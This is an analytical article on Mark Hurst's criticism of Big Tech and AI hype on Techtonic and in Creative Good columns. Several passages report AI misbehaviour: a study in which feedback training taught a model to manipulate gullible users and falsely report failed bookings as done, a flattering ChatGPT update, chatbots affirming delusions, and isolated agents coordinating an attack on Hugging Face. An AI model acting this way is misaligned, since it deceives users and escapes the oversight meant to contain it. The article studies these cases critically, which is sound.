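# Mark Hurst's criticism of Big Tech and AI hype on Techtonic and at Creative Good

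## Who Mark Hurst is and how Techtonic works

Mark Hurst is a New York writer, consultant and radio host who criticises the largest technology companies and the artificial intelligence they sell. In 1997 he founded Creative Good, a firm that advised businesses on their websites, and he now uses it to publish his columns as an email newsletter. Since September 2017 he has hosted *Techtonic*, a weekly talk show on WFMU, a Jersey City radio station with listeners across the New York area. He uses "Big Tech" to mean Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI firms tied to them, and describes their motive as "growth at any cost".

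The AI Hurst criticizes is mostly generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or computer code from patterns in large collections of other people's work. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one kind, the large language model (LLM). Engineers make an LLM by running an enormous amount of text through a program that predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results can be checked. When someone types a question, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true.

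### From consultant to critic

Hurst holds bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from MIT, according to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*. In a July 2026 column in the Creative Good archive, he mentions his time as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. In *Maybe we should all go offline* (2026), he dates his first email address to 1989, his first web page to 1994 and his online todo list to 2006. He calls the list the web's first, while his official biography describes it more narrowly as the first to work across platforms. He still runs it as Good Todo.

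A customer-experience consultant studies how ordinary people use a company's product and tells the company what to change. For a travel website, the consultant might sit beside customers trying to book a room, note where they give up, and recommend a shorter form or plainer labels. Designers call what the customer goes through the "user experience", or UX. Consultants in this field assume that what helps customers also helps the company, since a site people can use sells more and needs less telephone support. Hurst's clients came from fields including media, healthcare, finance and online retail. His book *Customers Included*, which reached a second edition in 2015, argued for bringing customers into product decisions. His earlier book, *Bit Literacy* (2007), taught readers to manage email by keeping the inbox empty.

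Hurst also ran a conference called Gel, short for "Good Experience Live". According to the history on its website, Gel dates to the autumn of 2002, when Hurst wanted to look at what makes any experience good, online or off. The first conference took place in Manhattan in May 2003. Some early speakers came from the industry he now criticizes. Marissa Mayer, later chief executive of Yahoo, and Stewart Butterfield, who went on to create Flickr and Slack, both spoke in 2003. Jimmy Wales gave his first talk about Wikipedia there in 2005.

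Hurst's February 2013 column *The Google Glass feature no one is talking about* was an early sign of a change. Google Glass was a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display. Hurst started from a consultant's premise, that the product would succeed or fail on the experience it created, and then asked about the experience of everyone except the user. If one person wearing Glass boarded a bus with fifty passengers, the headset could send video of all of them to Google's servers. Facial recognition, combined with the real names in Google's social network of the time, could identify them, and speech-to-text software could make their conversation searchable. Google, another company or a government agency could search it years later, even if the wearer never asked for that. Hurst wrote that existing tools made this technically possible, but he did not claim that Google planned it.

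Hurst reported in *Outcomes of the Google Glass column* (2013) that within two weeks the column had more than 16,000 shares on Facebook, and the Guardian and the Telegraph had quoted it or run excerpts. He found one public response from Google, whose spokesperson expected that "behaviors and social norms will develop over time", which Hurst translated as "get used to it".

He was still advising companies, though, and in 2014 he gave a talk to a large travel business. Afterwards the design team took him aside, and one designer told him, "We're lying to our users." Managers were ordering misleading designs because the designs raised profits. Hurst thinks he answered by pointing to the section of his book on office politics. He told the story in *Why I'm losing faith in UX* (2021) and concluded that the team had been right to doubt him, because no book or workshop was going to change who held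 power in that company.

The 2021 column divides the history of UX into three periods. From 1997 to 2007, companies paid to make their products better for customers. From 2008 to 2018, designers lost influence to data and algorithms, which Hurst blames largely on finance people who moved from Wall Street to Silicon Valley. In the third period, which overlaps the end of the second, UX became "user exploitation". His main example is Amazon, which had once talked about little except customer experience. A Norwegian consumer group had complained that cancelling a Prime subscription meant going through six separate pages, each of which nudged the customer to stay. The example suits his argument because easy cancellation helps customers but costs the company money, contrary to the old assumption that their interests align. Hurst gives much less evidence for the wider history. He provides no figures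 for the migration from Wall Street, and he allows that good teams still exist. He also blames New York's unusable Covid vaccine websites on well-paid Big Tech jobs that drew designers away, but he doesn't show that those designers would otherwise have built better ones.

The designer Scott Berkun replied to the essay in *How To Put Faith in Design*. He argued that companies may make things that improve people's lives, but they hire people only to serve the company's goals. The public, he wrote, had to shame carmakers for years before they put in seat belts. If Berkun is right, profit and usability happened to coincide in the good years before 2008, and companies changed afterwards mostly because they found more profitable uses for designers, not because they turned bad. Hurst's own description of the early period, when firms "saw a material benefit" from improving their products, fits that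 reading quite well.

According to Gel's history, Hurst's outlook changed in 2016, when he suspended the conference because creating good experiences had come to seem outdated. That account is retrospective, but the dates of his projects support it. In 2017 he held two events under the name Skeptech, which questioned digital technology, and started *Techtonic*. He broke with his own profession later, in the 2021 column, though even that ends with an offer to work for teams without "a toxic business model".

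Gel returned on October 2–3, 2026, this time as a gathering for people looking for alternatives to Big Tech. It was held at a roller-skating rink in Accord, New York, which was suggested by friends who had helped revive it, according to a profile in the Hudson Valley magazine Chronogram (2026). Hurst told the magazine that "technology" does not have to mean AI data centres, and he named community radio as one of the country's greatest technological innovations.

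### An hour on Mondays

The first *Techtonic* aired on September 11, 2017, at six in the evening. The episode page for Hurst's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2017) lists an interview with Scott Heiferman, a co-founder of the events site Meetup, under the title "Alexa Doesn't Love You". A phone-in called "Creep of the Week" followed, which included a discussion of robot vacuum cleaners and the data they collect about people's homes. Listeners commented on the page during the broadcast, and Hurst replied. One of them mentioned that Tesla had just sent a software update to cars in Florida to give drivers extra range to flee a hurricane. Hurst saw a problem in this apparent kindness and asked, "Shouldn't all the power in our tools be OURS to use (at all times)?"

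The show still airs in its Monday slot. A typical edition has a short introduction, an interview of around 40 minutes, about ten minutes of commentary by Hurst and a closing song. More than 40 other stations in North America and Europe carry it, according to the community-radio federation NFCB. It is the first programme WFMU has syndicated in over 65 years, according to Wave Farm's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2026).

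Some weeks Hurst has no guest and talks through the news. One such show, on November 6, 2023, was about "tech villains". Its page in Hurst's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2023) states a premise, "whenever a company acts unethically, someone had to approve the decision", and then gives the links and extracts behind the broadcast. They include a New York Times report on a $328 million settlement between New York State and the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft, and a Wall Street Journal article on an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users under 16 recalled unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Listeners can check all of this, which is a strength of the format. But the "villain" label is cruder than the sources, because it groups Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had convicted of fraud four days earlier, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was included for an essay and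 for the investments his firm had promoted.

That essay led to one of the show's odder features. Andreessen had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* three weeks before. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) describes it as a challenge to pessimism that celebrates technology as "a liberating force". Ben Grosser, an artist and professor at the University of Illinois, responded by deleting most of the text and leaving the remaining words in their original order, a method he calls redaction poetry. He looks for terms an author keeps repeating, such as growth, markets and scale, and hides what surrounds them. Hurst performed the result on air that November. He played the recording again after interviewing Grosser in *Ben Grosser, artist and creator of Minus, a better social network* (2024). Minus allows each user 100 posts.

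Grosser later did the same with an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and in 2026 with Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that AI becomes safe and beneficial if as many people as possible have their own "personal superintelligence". In *Zuckerberg's The Future is for Everyone as Redaction Poetry*, Grosser (2026) found this text harder to cut because Zuckerberg hedges and answers objections in advance. Grosser therefore aimed to expose how Zuckerberg acts beneath what he says. One line of the poem reads "to be part of the future, everyone must … use superintelligence". Hurst read this poem on *Techtonic* too, and Grosser notes with pleasure in *Interview with WFMU New York* that Hurst has now recorded all three.

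The method works as satire because every word is the target's own, but it is weak evidence of what the target believes. Grosser himself joined "must" to "use", and the qualifications he removes often contain the argument. Someone reading the poem on a screen can compare it with the original, and Hurst's 2023 page linked to Andreessen's full text, but someone listening in a car has only the performance. According to the summary of an August 2026 show in This Week in Startups' *All Episodes*, one of the hosts praised Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay as his smartest public-relations move in years, a promise of abundance in return for not banning new data centres. Grosser and that host both treat the essay as a sales pitch, though they disagree about whether it deserves praise.

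Hurst mostly interviews authors, journalists, academics and campaigners. Guests who have discussed AI or the ideas behind it include the surveillance scholar Chris Gilliard, the science writer Adam Becker, and the linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna, who appeared together in June 2025. Other guests include the novelist Cory Doctorow and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

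People who build AI at the large companies, or who defend it, are hard to find on Techtonic. Of 20 episodes from July to December 2025 in the listing for WFMU's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst*, 13 were interviews by Hurst, and none of the guests was there to speak for an AI company. The same is true of six episodes from spring 2024 in the podcast feed of Hurst's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* and ten from spring 2026 in RSS Parrot's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst on WFMU*. These 36 shows are a sample from nine years of episodes, so there may well be an exception. The show has given some time to creative uses of AI. Hurst's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2018) devoted an episode to "AI-inspired music", and an April 2024 show on generated music with a fellow WFMU presenter closed with a track credited to "AI". But Zuckerberg and Andreessen appear only in clips or texts that Hurst has picked, so they can't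 respond. Listeners seldom argue the other side in the comments. During the 2023 villains show, one listener defended Elon Musk as a man who at least builds rockets and cars, and another replied that Musk had never built anything.

### Money and the record

Hurst asks readers to pay for his work directly. The newsletter is free, but Creative Good members get access to a private discussion forum, and in 2026 they also got $50 off a Gel ticket. The registration page of Gel (2026) listed early tickets at $200, with a rise to $250 planned for mid-May. By the time of the Chronogram profile, the price was $350, or $75 for qualifying students and artists. Hurst hoped for 100 to 150 people, so even 150 tickets at $350 would have brought in $52,500 before costs. WFMU is non-commercial and relies on listeners' donations, according to The Kurzweil Library's *a Little Slice of Tech Pie + Techtonic*.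 *Techtonic* spent two weeks of March 2026 on the station's fundraising marathon.

This arrangement leaves Hurst freer to offend technology companies than a consultant with clients in the industry would be. It also gives him a stake in an audience that shares his alarm, and he has products to sell to that audience. Creative Good's home page advertises Good Todo as a list "that doesn't track you".

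Hurst gives his views in columns and on his radio show. The columns are dated essays in his own words, usually with links to what he has read, and 20 of them appeared between April 22 and November 6, 2026. The radio show is harder to use as a source because an episode page may list Hurst's own contribution only as "Mark's comments" and a start time, with no transcript. The page also gives the running order, the guest and often a long list of links, so it is good evidence of what he covered and which sources he recommended. His conclusions are on the recording, and a link to an article does not show that he agrees with all of it. The pages are more reliable than memory for dates. Grosser, in *Interview with Techtonic on WFMU Radio in NYC*, recalls first hearing the Andreessen reading in October 2023, but the episode page lists it on November 6.

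## AI as a sales term: Hurst on boom and doom

Companies that sell AI promise that it will cure diseases and make everyone rich, and some of their leaders also warn that it could kill everyone. Hurst thinks both claims help keep money coming in. He was making this argument about the promises by September 2024 at the latest, and he made it most directly about the warnings two years later, when they were widely reported.

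### The bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, often because they hope to resell it at a higher price. On September 23, 2024, Hurst broadcast a solo show called *What if no one wants AI?* Under the first heading on its page, "The AI bubble is ready to pop", he listed a summary of a Goldman Sachs report and a survey by the freelance marketplace Upwork. The Goldman report, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, predicted limited gains in productivity and lower returns than investors hoped for. In the Upwork survey, 96% of bosses expected AI to make their staff more productive, while 77% of workers said it made them less productive. The Goldman report is directly relevant to whether there is a bubble because it addresses returns. The survey shows only that many workers found the tools of 2024 a nuisance, and those tools have improved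 a great deal since.

Four days later, in *Full of slop until the bubble pops* (2024), Hurst cited an $8.2 million funding round as a warning sign. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had led the round for a startup whose software transcribes and summarises veterinary appointments. The deal reminded him of Pets.com, an online pet shop that failed in the dotcom crash of 2000. He granted that the veterinary software "probably has some use", just as Pets.com had a few customers, but predicted, "The AI bubble is going to pop". He added that no one knows when.

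The comparison is weak evidence because the likeness between the two companies is mostly that both businesses involve pets. Hurst doesn't say how much of the veterinary company investors bought, what its software costs to run or how many vets would pay for it, so a reader can't judge whether the investors overpaid. The dotcom crash also supports his argument less than he wants. Investors lost fortunes, but people kept using the web, and other online pet shops later did well. Hurst's own history of web design counts 1997 to 2007 as the good years, even though the crash happened in the middle of that period.

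More than a billion people now use AI, which answers the question in the show's title, at least if taken literally. While Hurst was on the air, a listener who takes minutes for a municipal board commented that Zoom's automatic transcript was "hugely helpful", though not helpful enough to make AI worth keeping. Another commented that they had asked a chatbot a hard question about web code after a search engine failed. User numbers don't settle the financial question, though, because many people use AI free or find it built into products they already had.

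Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. An investor willing to pay 25 times a company's yearly profit would need Anthropic to earn $70 billion a year to justify that price. The sale shows that many investors expect profits on that scale, but investors also expect large profits in a bubble.

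Hurst gets better support from the Bank of England. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips. Lenders want repayment on a fixed date whether or not the profits have arrived, so a disappointment could hurt people who never bought an AI share. But the Bank only warned of a risk, whereas Hurst predicted a crash. He gave no date, so nothing that has happened so far can prove him wrong, but anyone who sold AI shares because of his column would have missed a long rise.

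Whether AI is overvalued and whether it is useless are separate questions, and the second now has a much clearer answer. The day after the flotation, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. The proof is very little guide to what Anthropic's shares are worth. Competition between AI companies could pass most of the benefit to users and leave shareholders with little, as happened to investors in many railways that kept carrying passengers.

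By then Hurst was drawing much the same distinction himself. In Plutopia News Network's *Mark Hurst* (2026), a podcast from November 16, he said that AI would run on people's own computers and become "a normal technology like anything else", though he didn't expect anyone to thank Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg for it. He said he made limited use of it himself, for searches that he checked against original sources. He still worried about a speculative bubble. One of the hosts, Jon Lebkowsky, suggested that useful AI might outlast inflated expectations, which is close to Hurst's own forecast.

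### The magic word

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna came on *Techtonic* in June 2025, just after publishing *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype. Hurst's accompanying column, *Let’s call AI something else* (2025), opens with the claim that "AI" doesn't mean anything. He takes this from the book, which calls "AI" a marketing term that "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies". On this view, people use the term to get others excited. Hurst finds this circular, since companies "say the magic word" to get people excited about the magic word.

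Hurst's own examples show how loosely companies use the term "AI". In 2024 he made fun of dumbbells that use AI to count repetitions and of a $10,000 basketball hoop with a screen and a camera. These products have little in common with a chatbot technically, and a customer who has heard that "AI" can write essays may expect too much of the dumbbells. But a broad term used to sell things can still mean something, just as quack tonics sold as "medicine" don't make antibiotics a fraud.

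Bender and Hanna suggest replacing "AI" with a ridiculous phrase, such as "mathy maths" or SALAMI, short for "Systemic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". Hurst quotes questions that Stefano Quintarelli asked in 2019, including "Will SALAMI have emotions?" and whether a person could fall in love with a SALAMI. Removing the word "intelligence" exposes claims that were persuasive only because the word invites people to imagine a mind before anyone has given a reason to think there is one.

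The joke makes true sentences sound just as silly. "SALAMI will prove the Riemann hypothesis" would have sounded as absurd in 2025 as the questions about love, but it came true the following year. So the exercise helps people notice when they have been persuaded by a word, but it is a poor way to find out what the software can do.

This column is also in some tension with the 2024 broadcast, in which Hurst cited a study in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*. The researchers found that people were less willing to buy products, from vacuum cleaners to health services, when the description mentioned AI. If the word puts customers off, it is an odd marketing term. Most likely, companies use it mainly to appeal to investors. This fits Hurst's list of those who need the magic word, which starts with venture capitalists and startups seeking funding. It would also explain why companies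 keep adding AI to products whose users, as he complains, didn't ask for it.

Hurst doesn't reject automation that works. He repeats Bender and Hanna's example of the automatic blood-pressure monitor in a doctor's office, which does a rote task and frees the staff for work that needs judgment. He also invokes the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. As he tells it, they opposed systems that exploited workers and turned out shoddy goods, not automation itself. When he ends by calling AI's promises "nothing but a con", he is attacking what companies say about the machines.

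### The machine god

Calling AI a "god" is an even bigger claim than calling it "intelligent". In *The pope and the machine god* (May 29, 2026), Hurst writes about Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, which warns of a "Babel syndrome" and the idolatry of profit. Hurst had tried to sell a book on the same theme a year earlier but found no publisher. He contrasts the pope with the people whom the New York Times reporter Cade Metz met at "A.G.I. House", a $68 million mansion used for meetings and programming events. One of them compared AI to the Second Coming. Hurst's main fear here is that people will defer to such systems. He says that their makers are already "conferring on them decision authority in all sorts of areas", which would be dangerous even if nobody thought the systems were alive.

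Hurst doesn't think AI models are alive. He calls an AI model "a pile of linear algebra" and "essentially a giant spreadsheet", and says he can't see it as sentient, or able to feel. He then shows a picture of a cheese grater with what look like eyes and a smile, captioned with a question about whether it is conscious.

The joke makes a fair point about chatbots, because people see faces and personalities in all sorts of things. It works less well against Chris Olah, whom Hurst goes on to criticise. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of its models, spoke beside the pope at the Vatican and said his team had found "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Hurst takes this to mean "our AI sure seems alive". But Olah was describing the model's internal states, not the impression it makes on users. The word "functionally"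 also limits his claim, because a state can affect a system's behaviour much as fear affects a person's without the system feeling afraid.

The spreadsheet comparison doesn't settle it either. An LLM runs on arithmetic, but philosophers disagree about whether enough arithmetic of the right kind could amount to a mind. Hurst says that "AI-as-alive" has trillions of dollars behind it, but he doesn't explain how a company would profit from a product that can grieve. Such a product might attract fascinated customers, but it might also lead to awkward demands about how the company treats it.

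By September he was writing about the apocalypse, and in *The end of the world and our chance to stop it* (2026) the danger comes from billionaires. Hurst had interviewed Gil Duran, whose book *The Nerd Reich* argues that technology magnates want to replace democracy with privately owned states. Hurst writes that these men look forward to the end of the world because they expect a better life afterwards, or even an eternal one. In his account, the AIs belong to the billionaires and help them rule, and he doesn't suggest that the machines will turn on everyone. His remedy is for people to meet face to face.

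### Doom as marketing

In *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (September 17, 2026), Hurst recommended a documentary by Valerie Veatch that the PBS series Independent Lens had premiered three days earlier. He called the film well timed because the press seemed to care only about whether AI would kill everyone. He blamed this focus on "the oligarchs' desperate need to keep the AI bubble inflated". He finds it laughable that they call AI a god and a nuclear weapon and also say it will cure cancer. He says the real harms, such as government surveillance, go unreported.

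A technology can be both very dangerous and very beneficial without contradiction. Nuclear physics led to both bombs and cancer treatment. Hurst partly withdraws the charge of contradiction a few paragraphs later, when he writes that the oligarchs are "right to warn us about AI" but do it in a self-serving way. He seems to think that AI is dangerous because of what companies and governments do with it, and that talk of extinction distracts from this.

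The idea that doom sells AI is older than Hurst's column. In spring 2023, the journalist Brian Merchant wrote that scaring customers is no problem "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, where she argued that alarm also attracts investors and staff, who want to work on something that matters. But she also attacked people with no AI to sell, such as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the grounds that "AI panic is their product". On that reasoning, a warning is suspect whether or not the speaker sells AI, so the speaker's motive can't be used to tell good warnings from bad ones.

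A better case comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives protect themselves in the opposite way, by pointing to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a halt to new language models, but none of them stopped developing them. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened their profits. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had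 designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken the Act some months after that.

He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. He points out that a Commission document from 2021 listed no risk of societal collapse, but the order of events doesn't show that one caused another. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and officials could have changed their minds because the technology had changed. Asking governments to stop your own product is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Hurst thinks the warnings are meant for investors, while Kayser-Bril thinks they are meant for lawmakers. Both could be right, but evidence for one view is not evidence for the other.

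The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has a broader suspicion of forecasts. Hurst's July column for Creative Good, *Big Tech predicts the future, to our detriment*, opens with the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying about the best way to predict the future. Véliz develops a similar theme in *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from The Maybe, where she calls a prediction a command disguised as a description. If an executive says AI will soon do everyone's job, and managers believe it, they buy the software and reorganise, and the forecast comes true. This explains a good deal about the boom, but the argument doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction, because people who believe those have every reason to stop them coming true.

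In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) recommends asking of forecasts of doom who is speaking, who gains if people believe them and what data they have. These are sensible questions, and some of the people who gave warnings that autumn seem fairly credible when judged by them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, as the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in *AISN #81*. He said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, which is unlikely to have helped Anthropic sell shares two months later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind today's AI, went further in October in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which is unlikely to be marketing for those companies because it advises their staff to quit.

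Coxon and Bengio could have other motives, such as reputation, and they could also be sincere but mistaken. A motive is a reason to discount someone's word, but it can't show that what they say is false. The same applies to Hurst. He accuses the oligarchs of selling fear in a column that ends by telling readers that Gel tickets go up in price the next day, but his interest in selling tickets doesn't make him wrong about surveillance.

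For a claim this important, it makes more sense to look for evidence that the interested party didn't produce. Hurst includes "security breaches by autonomous agents" in his list of breathless company announcements. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of actions on a computer. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack happened, and calling it hype doesn't explain it, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

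### The angry interviewer

Six weeks later, Hurst took an AI bot's misbehavior very seriously. *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, from October 30, describes a video of a job interview in which the bot asked the questions and the applicant answered in gibberish as a prank. The bot's on-screen face scowled, and it told him "This is pathetic" and "This is an absolute waste of my time."

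Hurst thinks Silicon Valley has crossed a line by programming machines to show their owners' contempt. Older systems responded to nonsense with an error message or an apology, and another interview bot, which he had played on the show some weeks before, repeated the nonsense back. In keeping with the Halloween theme, he compares AI platforms to a zombie invasion, but he adds that the machines are "not really possessed". He says the real monsters are those who designed them that way, and he gives them rhyming names, including "Schmoogle" and "Schmaltman".

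Hurst treats the bot's behaviour as a real danger, but as a sign of what its owners are like. That fits the rest of his writing, in which he also treats the machine as having no will of its own. In May he denied that AI has feelings, and in September he blamed the billionaires for the apocalypse.

Hurst lacks evidence that anyone designed the scowl. He doesn't say which company made the bot or what instructions it had, and a prankster's clip is weak evidence for a claim about "trillion-dollar companies". Someone may have told the bot to be strict with time-wasters. Or it may have produced the insults because people in its training text talk that way when they lose patience, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. Hurst's spreadsheet comparison obscures this second possibility, because someone types in the formulas in an ordinary spreadsheet, whereas the engineers who train an LLM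 often learn how it will behave only afterwards.

Many researchers who warn about AI worry about this. They fear that the makers can't reliably get the behaviour they want, and that the mistakes will matter more as the systems grow more capable. They don't think that demons possess the machines, and most don't accuse the makers of wanting the bad behaviour. Hurst could accept all of that and still blame the companies, since they chose to put the bot in front of job applicants before they knew what it would say.

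## Harm to users, search and creative work

Hurst wrote in June 2026 that most of what people get from Big Tech's data centres is "sludge, slop, and psychosis", though he allowed for "occasional and localized benefits". He didn't try to measure the harms or the benefits. He worries about people who confide in chatbots, look things up online, or make music or write for a living, and his evidence of harm is better for some of these groups than for others.

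### Chatbots and "AI psychosis"

Hurst wrote in his 2023 essay *Sassy AIs are not the problem* that ChatGPT had "all the hallmarks of a tech fad", much like cryptocurrency the season before. He worried about the half-dozen companies that would use it for surveillance and manipulation, and he thought talk of chatbots "coming alive" distracted people from that.

By 2025 journalists were reporting harm from conversations with chatbots. Hurst's June 28 column for Creative Good, *The real threat posed by AI chatbots* (2025), starts with two such cases. A woman in Idaho told Rolling Stone that ChatGPT had given her husband "blueprints to a teleporter" and an "ancient archive" about the builders of the universe. The New York Times reported that when Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, asked ChatGPT whether he could fly off the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it with all his soul, it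 answered that he would not fall if he truly believed it. The press calls such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis.

Hurst cautions that ChatGPT may simply be at hand when someone has a breakdown, rather than causing it, in which case it is "an amplifier of an existing problem". He quotes Emanuel Maiberg of the technology site 404 Media, who saw no indication that AI had caused these people's illnesses but worried about its effect on those prone to them. A chatbot can still do serious harm by agreeing with a dangerous delusion, such as a man's belief that he can fly.

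Hurst extends the worry to children. He states as fact that a chatbot from Character.AI, a company with close ties to Google, encouraged a teenager's suicide. In June 2025 this was an allegation in a lawsuit against the company, and no court had tested it at trial. He also objects to the toymaker Mattel, which had just announced plans to put OpenAI's technology into its products. His criticism of Mattel is a prediction, because nobody had yet bought these toys.

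After describing the risk to vulnerable people, Hurst imagines a reader who objects that an LLM is only "a glorified autocomplete", a neutral technology with some unavoidable downsides. He replies that LLMs are "predatory toward the vulnerable – by design". As evidence, he cites *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 academic paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues that describes models learning to pick out manipulable users even when they are only 2% of all users.

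The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their test situations. Other language models played the users. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the customer couldn't see the failure. Each simulated user gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with new conversations. Within a few rounds the therapist was encouraging people to take drugs, and the booking assistant was telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

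At first, bad replies could win over every simulated user. Because that is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible to such replies. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others proper advice. This scored highest because encouragement won approval from the gullible users and lost it with everyone else. The result held even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

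Safeguards worked poorly. When the researchers had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking customers out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the original model from the AI therapist trained on a user group that was 2% gullible.

The experiment supports a narrower worry than Hurst's. He leaves out the words "In our settings, we find that", which come before the sentence he quotes from the abstract. The researchers chose the 2% figure and tested no real users, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people a chatbot could manipulate. The model also behaved well until they trained it on users' approval, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs are inherently predatory. However, Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's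 Gemma-2 models, and they expect the same from any training method that rewards a model for approval it can get by tricking people. Many companies also use paid raters, who can be fooled too, but a model usually has no information about the rater and so can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

"By design" is misleading if it means somebody wanted this outcome, because nobody told the model to look for gullible people. But companies choose what to reward, and they are responsible for that choice once they know what it can lead to.

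Hurst could have cited OpenAI's late April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days because the chatbot had started flattering users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Some of its testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, partly because people in small trials seemed to like it. This is close to what Hurst means by growth at any cost, although OpenAI did reverse the change and the episode doesn't show that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people.

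By September 2025 Hurst was less cautious. In Creative Good's *AI chatbots are not your friend, and neither is the Friend* (2025), where he also attacks a chatbot pendant, he writes that LLMs amplify mental health problems "and even induce 'AI psychosis'", and refers readers to the June column, where he had left the cause open. His new evidence is articles about wrecked marriages, a support group, and dozens of complaints that a journalist obtained through a freedom-of-information request. This evidence is reason to investigate, but it can't show what made people ill. It also can't show how common the problem is, because journalists look for striking cases and most people who are harmed never file a complaint.

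OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) roughly estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it counted people who showed signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. Some would have been ill anyway, and some may have got useful advice. To learn how much harm chatbots add, researchers would have to follow similar people over time and compare those who use chatbots more with those who use them less. Hurst's June position, that a chatbot can make an existing illness worse, fits this evidence better than his September one.

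### Search and slop

On May 14, 2024, Google began rolling out AI Overviews, AI-generated summaries placed above the links in its search results. Hurst's solo show *What's eating Google?* (2024) followed six days later. One of its examples came from Samantha Cole of 404 Media, who had asked Google for foods that end in "um" and got a list of three-letter foods, including "ahi", "eel" and "cow". Hurst's notes add "applum" and "bananum", though he says he doesn't know whether Google produced those.

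Listeners repeated the test during the broadcast. One typed almost the same words into Google and got "plum". ChatGPT gave another listener "Durum" and "Larum", and gave a third, who had worded the question more carefully, "Plum" and "Persimmon". LLMs process text in fragments that often contain several letters, so spelling questions are unusually hard for them. The example is funny, but it is a poor guide to how Google answers other kinds of questions, such as those about train times. The listeners' results also show how much an answer can change with the wording, so one screenshot is not a good basis for judging a search engine.

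Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, which is more useful. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

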